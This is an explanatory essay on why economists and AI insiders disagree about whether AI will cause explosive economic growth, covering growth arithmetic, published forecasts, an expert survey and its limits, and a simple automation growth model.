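# How economists respond to forecasts of explosive growth from AI

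## What a forecast of explosive growth claims

Explosive growth means economic growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year or more, around ten times the usual rate of about 2% in today's rich countries. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to cause explosive growth within a decade or two. Most economists who have published estimates expect AI to add less than three percentage points to annual growth, and many expect less than one. The two groups disagree about how AI and the economy work. They also misunderstand each other, because a "growth forecast" may be a best guess, an average, a scenario, or a model result that the model's own builders do not believe.

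### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and real GDP adjusts that value for inflation. Gross world product is the equivalent for the whole planet, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, explains as the number of people multiplied by their average income. Total output can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more, but only growth per head makes people richer on average. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson's report for the foundation, reports that output per head in the richest countries has risen by about 2% a year since 1900. Total world output grows at about 3% a year. The sceptical side in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk, points out that the American growth rate hardly changed as electricity, modern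 chemistry and computers arrived.

GDP weights each product by what people pay for it, so a huge productivity gain in one sector can have little effect on GDP. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, remarks that the statistics would barely change if farm productivity doubled again tomorrow. GDP tracks prosperity well across countries today, or across decades in the same country, but the economist Philip Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that it tracks prosperity poorly across the different futures that technology might bring. Someone who forecasts modest GDP growth may therefore still expect AI to change a great deal.

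Many of the cautious forecasts concern total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Economists find it by subtraction, and for the United States the sum looks roughly like this:

growth of output = growth of TFP + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour

The 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, puts this share at 60%. If hours worked grow by 0.5% and capital by 2.5%, together they account for 1.3 percentage points of output growth. If output grows by 2%, the remaining 0.7 points are TFP growth. Better technology also makes it worth building more machines, so a rise in TFP usually goes with a larger rise in output.

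Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually by doing most of the work that people now do. Some forecasters instead define it by the growth itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, known as the XPT, for AI experts and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. The tournament defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world GDP was more than 15% higher than in any earlier year. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a follow-up survey in which the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of such a year by 2070. They gave a 13% chance that cheap AI able to fully replace human labour, or something comparably profound, would arrive by then. They therefore thought that even if such AI arrived by 2070, explosive growth would probably not have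 occurred by then.

The threshold for explosive growth also varies. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary by a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses 30% a year. The paper it summarises, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), describes growth faster by "about an order of magnitude". Forecasting tournaments and bets often use 15%, and newspaper headlines use "double-digit". Several East Asian economies reached double-digit growth in the twentieth century while catching up with richer countries, whose technology they could adopt. But no large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year, and a country at the technological frontier has no more advanced economy to adopt technology from.

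### The arithmetic in levels

Because growth compounds, it is hard to grasp intuitively what a growth rate implies. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year. One that grows tenfold in that time grows at 16.6% a year, and after another 15 years at that rate it is a hundred times its original size. An economy growing at 100% a year doubles every year.

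| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 33,000 times | about a billion times |

Even these figures understate the growth that the high forecasts require, because growth would have to rise from its current rate. If the economy grew 2% a year for the first five years, it would have to grow about 25% a year for the next ten to be ten times larger after 15 years.

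Moll and Imas suspect that most people would name much lower growth rates if someone first asked them about levels. That seems likely, though they did not test it. However, people's sense of a plausible level comes from living in a world that grows at 2 or 3% a year, so the table shows how big a claim is but not whether it is false. Moll and Imas grant that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits.

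Some claims also sound more explosive than they are. On 9 September 2026, Elon Musk wrote that AI and robots would more than double the global economy in less than ten years (Phillips 2026, *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*). Doubling in ten years takes about 7% growth a year, which is more than twice the present world rate but well short of explosive. Later that month, Musk guessed that American growth would go from 2% to 4%, "maybe even more" (The Tribune, *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*).

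### Scenarios, best guesses and tails

A conditional forecast states what happens if some event occurs, such as very rapid AI progress by 2030. An unconditional forecast is the forecaster's overall prediction, averaged over every way things may go. People often quote conditional forecasts as though they were unconditional. Korinek and colleagues work out three scenarios for the United States. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one, and 32% higher in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15% a year. The researchers don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, and Financial Express's *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* clarified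 that it was not a prediction.

In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years after most businesses had adopted it. In the spring of 2026, according to the newsletter article *AI's phony war?*, the bank forecast that the economy would grow by just over 2% a year over the coming decade. That forecast has to allow for how long adoption takes.

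A model's output can be very far from what the people who worked on it believe. Epoch AI's GATE model simulates how investment in AI drives automation and growth, and on its default settings it produced growth of 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, called that figure extremely unlikely to prove right. They use the model for its qualitative lessons.

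Forecasts that seem to conflict can be compatible if they cover different periods. For example, Epoch AI puts the odds of growth of 30% or more by the end of this century at about even, or slightly better. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

A forecaster can report a median or a mean, and the two can differ widely when the forecast has a tail of unlikely, extreme outcomes. The median is the value with half the probability on either side of it, while the mean weights every outcome by its probability. If an economist sees a 10% chance of 20% growth and a 90% chance of 2% growth, her median is 2% and her mean is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8%. If she gives a journalist only the median, she will sound as if she expects AI to do little, even though she sees a 10% chance of growth ten times as fast.

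Compounding widens the gap. If whichever growth rate occurs lasts 15 years, the economy in her example ends up on average 2.75 times its present size, because the rare boom multiplies it fifteenfold. Steady growth at her mean rate of 3.8% would make it only 1.75 times its present size. Two honest summaries of the same beliefs can therefore differ greatly, and the boom may matter more than the most likely case to anyone planning pensions or tax policy.

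The finance researchers Wachter and Wachter, for example, ask in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) what chance of a productivity boom would justify technology firms' enormous spending on AI. Their answer includes a two-year window with a 50% chance each year of a boom that multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. Averaged over very different futures, their expected long-run growth is about 7% a year "but with substantial risk". Their scenarios for extra cumulative growth by 2030 range from 5 to 58 percentage points.

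Much of the public dispute is about how likely extreme outcomes are. Moll has bet that US real GDP per head will not rise by 15% in any year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), Moll pays $80,000 if it does and collects $20,000 if it does not; the philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are on the other side. The bet breaks even at a 20% chance of such a rise, so MacAskill and Patel could reasonably take it even if they think they will probably lose.

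The XPT shows the same pattern. It asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. After weeks of argument the median superforecaster said 2.5% and the median AI expert 25%, as Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts. That is a tenfold disagreement, yet both answers make such a year less likely than not, and a survey that asked only for the most likely growth rate might have missed it entirely. (The superforecasters' 2.5% by 2100 is also lower than their 3.8% by 2070, which cannot be right. People estimate chances this small very roughly.)

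### The range of published forecasts

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collects forecasts of AI's effect on growth over about a decade. The chart drawn from it divides the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". The second group includes Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a policy research group), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and papers from the IMF, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the OECD. The academics include Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and the best-known sceptic, Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, and Martin Baily with Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Cunningham also lists two far higher results, from the GATE model and from a paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. His single column of "annual excess growth" combines rather different quantities.

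| Forecast | Figure, % points a year | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 draft | 0.07 | US TFP; at most 0.71% in total over ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP, 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| IMF, 2025 | 0.2 | European productivity, about 1% over five years |
| ECB, 2025 | 0.29 | Euro-area TFP over ten years |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | US TFP; 0.4–0.9 for output per hour |
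| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | Productivity over the next decade |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | US output per hour, after widespread adoption |
| BIS, 2024 | 2.5 | GDP, if AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Productivity, in a projection where AI also speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Total growth rate if AI automates all work within 20 years |
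| GATE model, 2025 | 30 | Total world growth rate by 2035 on default settings |

The last two rows give total growth rates, while the others give additions to growth. Both of these totals are conditional, and Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, says in a remark quoted by Cunningham that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. The official estimates in the lower rows are also less independent than they seem, because the IMF and ECB papers apply Acemoglu's framework to Europe, and the BIS took its 1.5 points from earlier work, including Goldman's. Small changes in inputs can change the estimates a lot. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Acemoglu uses the same formula for TFP as Aghion and Bunel, whose median estimate of 0.68 points a year is nearly ten times his.

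The insiders' best-known figures are far higher and much less precise. Moll and Imas quote three. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told people on social media to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", advice that Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but Douglas does not specify in the quoted passage how often the economy would double, and three doublings in a decade would take about 23% a year. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both say "could" without giving a probability, so their figures may describe an unlikely extreme or a best guess.

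The two groups are less clearly divided than the chart suggests. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, estimates from how people use today's models that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, which is close to Goldman's figure, according to a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn by Zhao Ying (2026). Moll and Imas, who disagree with the insiders, think growth of 4 to 5% a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That is more than double the rate of under 2% that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve project for the coming decade.

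### Where growth stands now

The American economy now grows at about 2% a year, the rate Moll and Imas start from. The Congressional Budget Office expects 1.7% in the long run, and even the Federal Reserve's most optimistic projection is about 2.4%, according to Zhao. Growth in a single quarter can be well above or below these rates without any change in the trend. Statisticians usually quote American quarterly growth as an annual rate. This shows how much the economy would grow in a full year at that pace, so it magnifies anything unusual about the quarter. Quarterly figures also change as better data come in.

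The source of the growth matters more. Spending can lift output for a while by putting idle workers and machines to use, but a lasting rise in the growth rate requires the economy's capacity to expand faster. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), who was chief economist in the Obama White House, ran the effects of AI investment through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the accompanying stock-market boom brought the total to about 0.6%. These are one-off additions to the level of GDP that come through demand, and Furman warns that they could vanish if share prices fell. He believes that AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, though the signs are debatable and he describes seeing them "if you squint".

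Productivity is the better place to look for a change in trend. Zhao reports that in September 2026 AI's capabilities were improving very fast, yet TFP had not visibly surged. McCrory attributes this to the costly reorganisation of data and work that firms must pay for first. The absence of a surge is little evidence either way, because even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues looks ordinary at this stage. Almost all of the divergence between their three paths comes after 2027.

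## What economists predict when they are surveyed

The economists whose estimates Cunningham collected chose to write about AI and growth, and they answered slightly different questions. A survey can put the same questions to all its respondents, including economists who have never published an estimate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of this kind so far. The median economist surveyed expects the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. If AI progress is very fast, the forecast for the late 2040s rises to 3.5%. When the results came out, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a post on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted that they would remain the best estimates available for some time.

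### How the survey worked

Sixty-nine economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the others studied AI policy at American think tanks. Most of the economists had published on AI, economic growth or technological change. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's report on explosive growth, paid for the work.

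The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and the researchers offered prizes for the best written reasoning. They did not pay for accuracy, which nobody can check until 2030 or 2050.

Respondents forecast GDP growth unconditionally and then under each of three scenarios of AI progress. The "2030" forecast is average annual growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and the "2050" forecast is the same measure from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. For the unconditional forecast and the fastest scenario, respondents also gave a low figure, with a 10% chance that growth would fall below it, and a high figure, with a 10% chance that growth would exceed it.

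The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take an expert a day | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
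| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by people | Publishable after ordinary editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

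An ability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a professional, at a cost no higher than a professional's pay in 2025. The researchers told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could still keep businesses from using the AI. The rapid scenario therefore doesn't specify how many firms have automated their work by 2030, and each respondent had to judge that separately.

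### What the respondents forecast

Economists estimated the chance that a future panel of experts would pick each scenario as the closest match to the world in 2030. On average, they gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid scenario 14%. Other groups also thought the rapid scenario unlikely, with superforecasters giving it 13%, AI experts 16% and the public 18%.

The median growth forecasts were:

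| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2050, all things considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% is close to the 2.4% that the American economy averaged over the five years before the survey. It is higher than eight of the nine official and commercial forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight put growth in the late 2020s at 1.9 to 2.1%, while the White House budget office forecast 2.8%. Two forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists are therefore somewhat optimistic for their profession, and the gap is wider for later years.

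Even under rapid progress, the economists forecast slower growth than the 4.1% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The population was growing faster then, so growth per head in the rapid scenario might match or exceed the postwar rate. Karger and colleagues estimate that the rapid scenario would produce a GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. For both figures, the researchers assumed that the growth rate would change in a straight line from 2030 to 2045, a period the survey did not ask about.

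The survey shows that few economists expect explosive growth in either five-year window, but because of that gap in the questions, it can't rule out that some expect it in between. An economist who expected a boom in the 2030s that had faded by 2045 could enter a modest figure for 2050. One respondent made a similar point, writing that if the main burst of adoption came between 2040 and 2045, growth over the following five years would probably be much lower than if the burst came later.

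The economists' forecasts depend surprisingly little on how fast AI improves. Their medians for 2030 are 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

This matches their unconditional forecast, though the check is rough because it combines the medians of different people's answers. An economist who held these median views and became certain of rapid progress would raise their forecast by less than one percentage point. Karger and colleagues also analysed the spread of answers and concluded that economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will become.

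Economists' other answers help explain why they expect growth to rise so little. If AI progress is rapid, they expect output per hour to grow 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, about double the recent rate. But they also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute roughly half of that fall to AI. Output per hour would then rise faster than total output, because people would work fewer hours. In the same scenario, they expect TFP growth to reach 2.5% a year by 2050, up from about 1% now. These productivity gains would be large by historical standards, but much of the gain would not appear in GDP growth.

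### Unlikely but extreme outcomes

If AI progress is rapid, the median economist's range for growth in 2050 is 1.0% to 7.0%, and the AI experts' range is 2.3% to 9.3%. Explosive growth of 20 or 30% would be far above both ranges.

Some respondents forecast much higher growth. Under rapid progress, about a quarter of the economists saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more in 2050, and about a quarter of the AI experts gave 10% or more as their central forecast. Nearly a quarter of the economists (16 people) expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 if progress was rapid. These 16 also expected far fewer people to be working, with a median participation rate of 46.6% in 2050 against 58% among the other economists.

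To show the full spread of opinion, Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each person's three figures and then combined the curves. In the combined distribution for economists, there is a 10% chance that growth under rapid progress exceeds 6.4% in 2030 and 8.4% in 2050. The method has two weaknesses in representing forecasts of very high growth. A bell curve is symmetrical, so it fits badly if someone thinks that 3% growth is likely and 20% is possible. The researchers also capped the distributions at 10% to stop a few outliers from dominating, though they report that some experts forecast growth well above that. The AI experts' combined distribution reaches the cap. The cap doesn't affect the medians, but it removes the difference between forecasts of 12% and 30%, which is central to the debate about explosive growth. Unlike the 2022 tournament, the survey also did not ask directly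 for the chance of growth above a high threshold.

The researchers told respondents to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity might cease. One economist entered −100% as the low figure for 2050, citing at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and 20% growth as the best case, which they described as "material utopia for all".

### The reasons they gave

Respondents explained their forecasts in writing. The researchers used a language model to identify and count the common themes, and checked its work by hand.

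Economists who expected modest growth most often cited the diffusion lag, the time between a technology's invention and its widespread, productive use. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. One wrote that the typical manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity, and expected AI to spread faster, but not fast enough to change growth dramatically within five years. Another thought AI would spread faster than earlier technologies because firms can rent it through the cloud and don't need to build much themselves.

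Many economists also expected other trends to offset some of AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey, and its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. Some economists pointed to shortages of energy and chips and to the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Others doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

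The last of these reasons, the lack of precedent, is the weakest. Everyone in the debate agrees that such growth would be unprecedented, but that does not explain why AI would fail to cause it. Slow adoption and power shortages are mechanisms that can be tested as AI spreads. However, they are better reasons to expect low growth in 2030 than in 2050, when firms would have had 20 more years to reorganise and build.

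One economist, who forecast only 1.5% growth for 2030, argued that GDP would not capture much of what AI does. People pay nothing for many uses of a chatbot. If AI makes medical diagnosis cheaper, the measured value of that work may fall even though patients are better off. Much of the gain might go into the share prices of AI companies, which are not part of GDP. The economist also expected the gains to go to a small group of people, which would limit how much everyone else could buy. Such forecasters may agree with those who expect explosive growth about what the technology can do, and still forecast low growth.

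According to the Institute, the top fifth of forecasters expected high growth mainly because they thought AI would produce major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh any drag from demography or politics. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, since it is unclear whether it would include activity in space. One economist in this group, who forecast 4% growth for 2030, expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 whatever happened before 2030. This economist thought growth could rise as high as about 20% before natural resources, politics and people's capacity to consume held it back.

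Forecasters who give the median answer can have very different expectations. One superforecaster predicted 2.5% growth for 2030, which was the median, because they thought AI was overhyped in the short run. For 2050, the same person forecast 8%, or 10.4% if progress was rapid, assuming that quantum computing and nuclear fusion would make almost any task cheap to automate by then.

### Who answered, and who did not

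The weakest part of the survey is its sample. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished the survey (90 economists, 30 AI industry professionals and 27 policy researchers). Some did not meet the criteria, which left 69 economists, 27 people from industry and 25 from policy.

The researchers hoped to recruit 50 well-known economists. They invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, the members of a prominent panel of American economists, and 200 of the most highly ranked researchers at American institutions. Only two people from these groups are in the final sample. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the respondents "69 leading economists", but 42% of them had fewer than 1,000 citations. The results are better evidence about the views of working researchers who study growth and technology than about those of the profession's most influential members.

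The economists who took part were also younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Of the people invited, 57% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 26% of those who finished. To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced economists and those outside Europe. They call the effect on their results minimal, and the unconditional forecasts did not change. But the growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 4.0% to 3.5%, which removes a third of the extra growth economists had attributed to rapid progress. This suggests that senior economists in North America are more sceptical than the younger Europeans who answered in greater numbers.

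Weighting can correct only for traits the researchers measured. Economists who agree to spend eight hours thinking about AI may take it more seriously than colleagues who ignore the invitation, in which case the profession as a whole would forecast even less growth. Those most convinced of AI's importance may also have been too busy to take part. The first possibility seems more likely to me, but only because it needs fewer assumptions. The survey contains no evidence on either.

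The AI experts are an even smaller group, and they differ from the AI insiders whose forecasts make headlines. Only 27 of the experts worked in industry, and about half were policy researchers. Their median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress is 5.3%, well below the 10 to 15% that Amodei has mentioned. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations.

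### What may have pulled the answers towards the middle

Respondents entered each forecast on a screen that also showed a graph of past values. The graph of American growth since 1980 is useful background, but it may lead people to start from 2 or 3% and adjust. Karger and colleagues raise this as a possible reason why the forecasts were so moderate, but they did not test it, for example by hiding the graph from half of the respondents.

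Before they judged the scenarios, respondents also saw the results of an earlier survey. In June 2025, a panel of 361 experts had, on average, expected 30% of a future panel to choose slow progress, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. The economists' average for the moderate scenario was 47%. They gave the slow scenario somewhat more than the earlier panel had and the rapid scenario somewhat less, so they didn't simply copy the earlier answers.

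The researchers emailed economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent or surprising, and invited them to reconsider. They did this for forecasts of growth above 30% a year and for forecasts in which faster AI progress had the opposite effect from the one most people expected. They said that nobody had to change an answer that reflected their real view, and they later removed only forecasts with a clear logical inconsistency. The process lowered the economists' median forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%. Such emails catch typing errors, but they may also make someone who forecast 35% growth doubt that answer. The changes were too small to account for much of the gap between economists and AI insiders.

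The scenarios also became outdated quickly. In August 2025, shortly before the survey began, the best AI systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a professional about two hours, according to the research organisation METR. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI could handle half of the jobs that take a day, while human-run laboratories still made nearly all scientific breakthroughs. AI progress during 2026 has already exceeded parts of that scenario, so a respondent today could hardly give slow progress a 39% chance.

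Dropping the slow scenario and dividing its probability proportionally between the other two raises growth only from 2.5% to 2.8% in the same rough calculation. The economists would have to change their minds about how AI affects the economy, not just how quickly it improves, before their forecasts came close to explosive growth.

### A second panel in early 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same experts monthly over three years. Its February 2026 survey included a shorter version of the questionnaire. LEAP's economists are a useful check on the main sample because they are more eminent. When the panel began, 79% of them were professors, and they had a median of 2,200 citations.

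| Median economist | Main survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Growth in 2030, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 2050, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2030, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2050, rapid progress | 3.5% | 4.0% |

The LEAP economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the main survey's economists did, but their growth forecasts were almost the same. Karger and colleagues suggest that expectations about AI may have risen over the winter, though the two groups also contain different people, which could explain the difference in probabilities. Either way, the LEAP results make it less likely that the modest forecasts depend on who happened to answer the main survey. They also fit the calculation above, in which greater confidence in AI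 progress hardly changes the growth forecast.

LEAP also surveyed 51 computer scientists, a group missing from the main survey. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast is 5.0% growth in 2030 and 5.5% in 2050. The panel's experts from AI companies and policy organisations gave 4.0% and 6.0%, and about a quarter of these experts expected growth of 11% or more in 2050. The people closest to the technology expect more growth than economists, but most still forecast far less than 20 or 30%, even when they assume AI can outdo people at most tasks.

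### Growth over a century

An older way to survey economists about long-run growth is to ask for a single rate over many decades, without scenarios. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the review of explosive growth with Erdil, described one such survey at a Stanford seminar in October 2025. According to *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, an account of the seminar, the respondents were leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Chad Jones and Robert Gordon. They expected the world economy to grow by around 2% a year over the coming century, and most gave a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 4%.

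This range mostly rules out a long period of explosive growth. If the economy grew by 20% a year for 20 years and by 2% in the other 80, its average growth over the century would be 5.4%, well above the range. A shorter boom would fit within the range. Ten years at 20% and 90 years at 2% average 3.7%, even though the economy would end the century about five times larger than with steady 2% growth. A forecast for a whole century is therefore weaker evidence about the chance of a brief explosion than it seems.

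Besiroglu contrasted these figures with the expectations of AI researchers, some of whom foresee growth above 100% a year. He argued that economists extrapolate from the steady growth since the Second World War and prefer to study technologies that already exist. He is a committed participant in the debate and runs a company called Mechanize, but the long-run forecasts of growth specialists in the survey he cited do fall within a narrow range.

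### Polls that do not ask for a number

Other well-known surveys ask economists whether AI will help the economy, but not how much. The Clark Center, which runs the panel of prominent American economists mentioned above, publishes a statement and asks panelists whether they agree, disagree or are uncertain. They vote under their own names and say how confident they are.

Clark Center's *AI and Growth* asked economists whether they agreed that adopting AI would lead to "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per head in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Another Clark Center poll asked about the effect over the following two decades, and whether it would be substantially bigger than the internet's. Neither poll defined "substantial", so an economist who expects growth to rise from 2% to 2.7% could agree with the first statement, as could one who expects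 27%. Karger and colleagues report that most panel members agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. *AI and Growth* notes that the European and American panels gave similar answers.

For its *Chief Economists' Outlook*, the World Economic Forum (2026) asked chief economists which industries would see productivity gains from AI, and when. Respondents were optimistic about productivity, though many also expected AI-related share prices to fall in the United States. Such a survey can show that economists think AI is useful, but not whether they expect growth of 2.5% or 25%.

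Panel members' comments are often more informative than their votes. In the *AI and Growth* poll, Acemoglu wrote that there was huge uncertainty, that applications able to raise productivity substantially did not yet exist, and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. In another Clark Center poll about AI, Kenneth Judd of Stanford agreed with the statement but expected adoption to be slow because people dislike change and losing status. Caroline Hoxby, also of Stanford, voted "Uncertain" and rated her confidence at 10. She wrote that AI replaces some jobs and not others, so working out its overall effect requires a complex analysis of the whole economy, and that she had not yet seen a convincing one.

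## The argument for explosive growth and the objections to each step

When the economists in the surveys assumed very rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast rose by only about one percentage point. People who forecast explosive growth think that such AI would change how the economy grows, in four steps:

1. AI and robots become able to do nearly all the work that people do.
2. Firms can then build labour as they build machines, so adding more capital no longer brings diminishing returns.
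3. AI also does research, so new ideas arrive faster.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of land, energy or customers, holds output back.

Growth economists on both sides accept that growth could explode if all of this happened, but they disagree about whether and when such conditions will hold. Moll and Imas, who consider 4 to 5% growth a more reasonable baseline, note that an undergraduate growth model with harmless-looking numbers can produce a short burst of explosive growth, because automation removes labour as a limit on output. They doubt that the real economy will meet the model's conditions within 10 to 15 years, and they name five. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. Someone would have to buy the output, and firms would have to invest to make it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy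 much value, and automated research would have to make technology advance explosively.

### What happens when machines replace workers

A common model of the economy makes output Y depend on technology A, the stock of capital K and the amount of labour L:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and to workers. With a capital share of 0.4, a country that doubles its machines and buildings while its workforce stays the same raises output by only 32%, since 2^0.4 is 1.32. If it doubles the workforce too, output doubles. A country can double its capital in a decade or two, but it can't double its workforce that fast, which is why Epoch AI considers very fast growth unlikely without automation.

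Now suppose that machines can do everything that workers do. Firms no longer need L, and output becomes proportional to capital, Y = A × K. Each year the country invests a share s of its output in new capital and loses a fraction d of its old capital to wear, so output grows at

growth = s × A − d

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), assume an investment share of 20%, depreciation of 5% and a capital stock worth about two and a half years of output, so A is 0.4. Growth is then 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03, or 3% a year.

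This growth could continue forever with no new technology and no more workers, whereas in the ordinary model growth from accumulating capital alone fades out. But the world economy already grows at 3% a year, so replacing workers removes a limit on growth without making it fast. At the same investment share, growth of 30% would need each unit of capital to produce 1.75 units of output a year, more than four times as much as now.

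Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI workers could be cheap enough to close that gap. They combine the price of computing hardware with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and conclude that a machine able to do one person's work might cost about $15,000. If firms could build such machines, growth would exceed 30% a year in a country that saved and invested at least 20% of its output, even if technology did not improve. Western countries have saved about that much in the past, and some East Asian countries far more. In their formula, 30% growth would require a saving rate of 46% if each machine cost $50,000, and would be impossible at any saving rate if each cost more than $150,000.

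The $15,000 figure is uncertain because it assumes that AI software uses computation as efficiently as the brain does, and the estimate for the brain is itself a best guess. It also covers only computing and electricity, not the robot body that a plumber's replacement would need.

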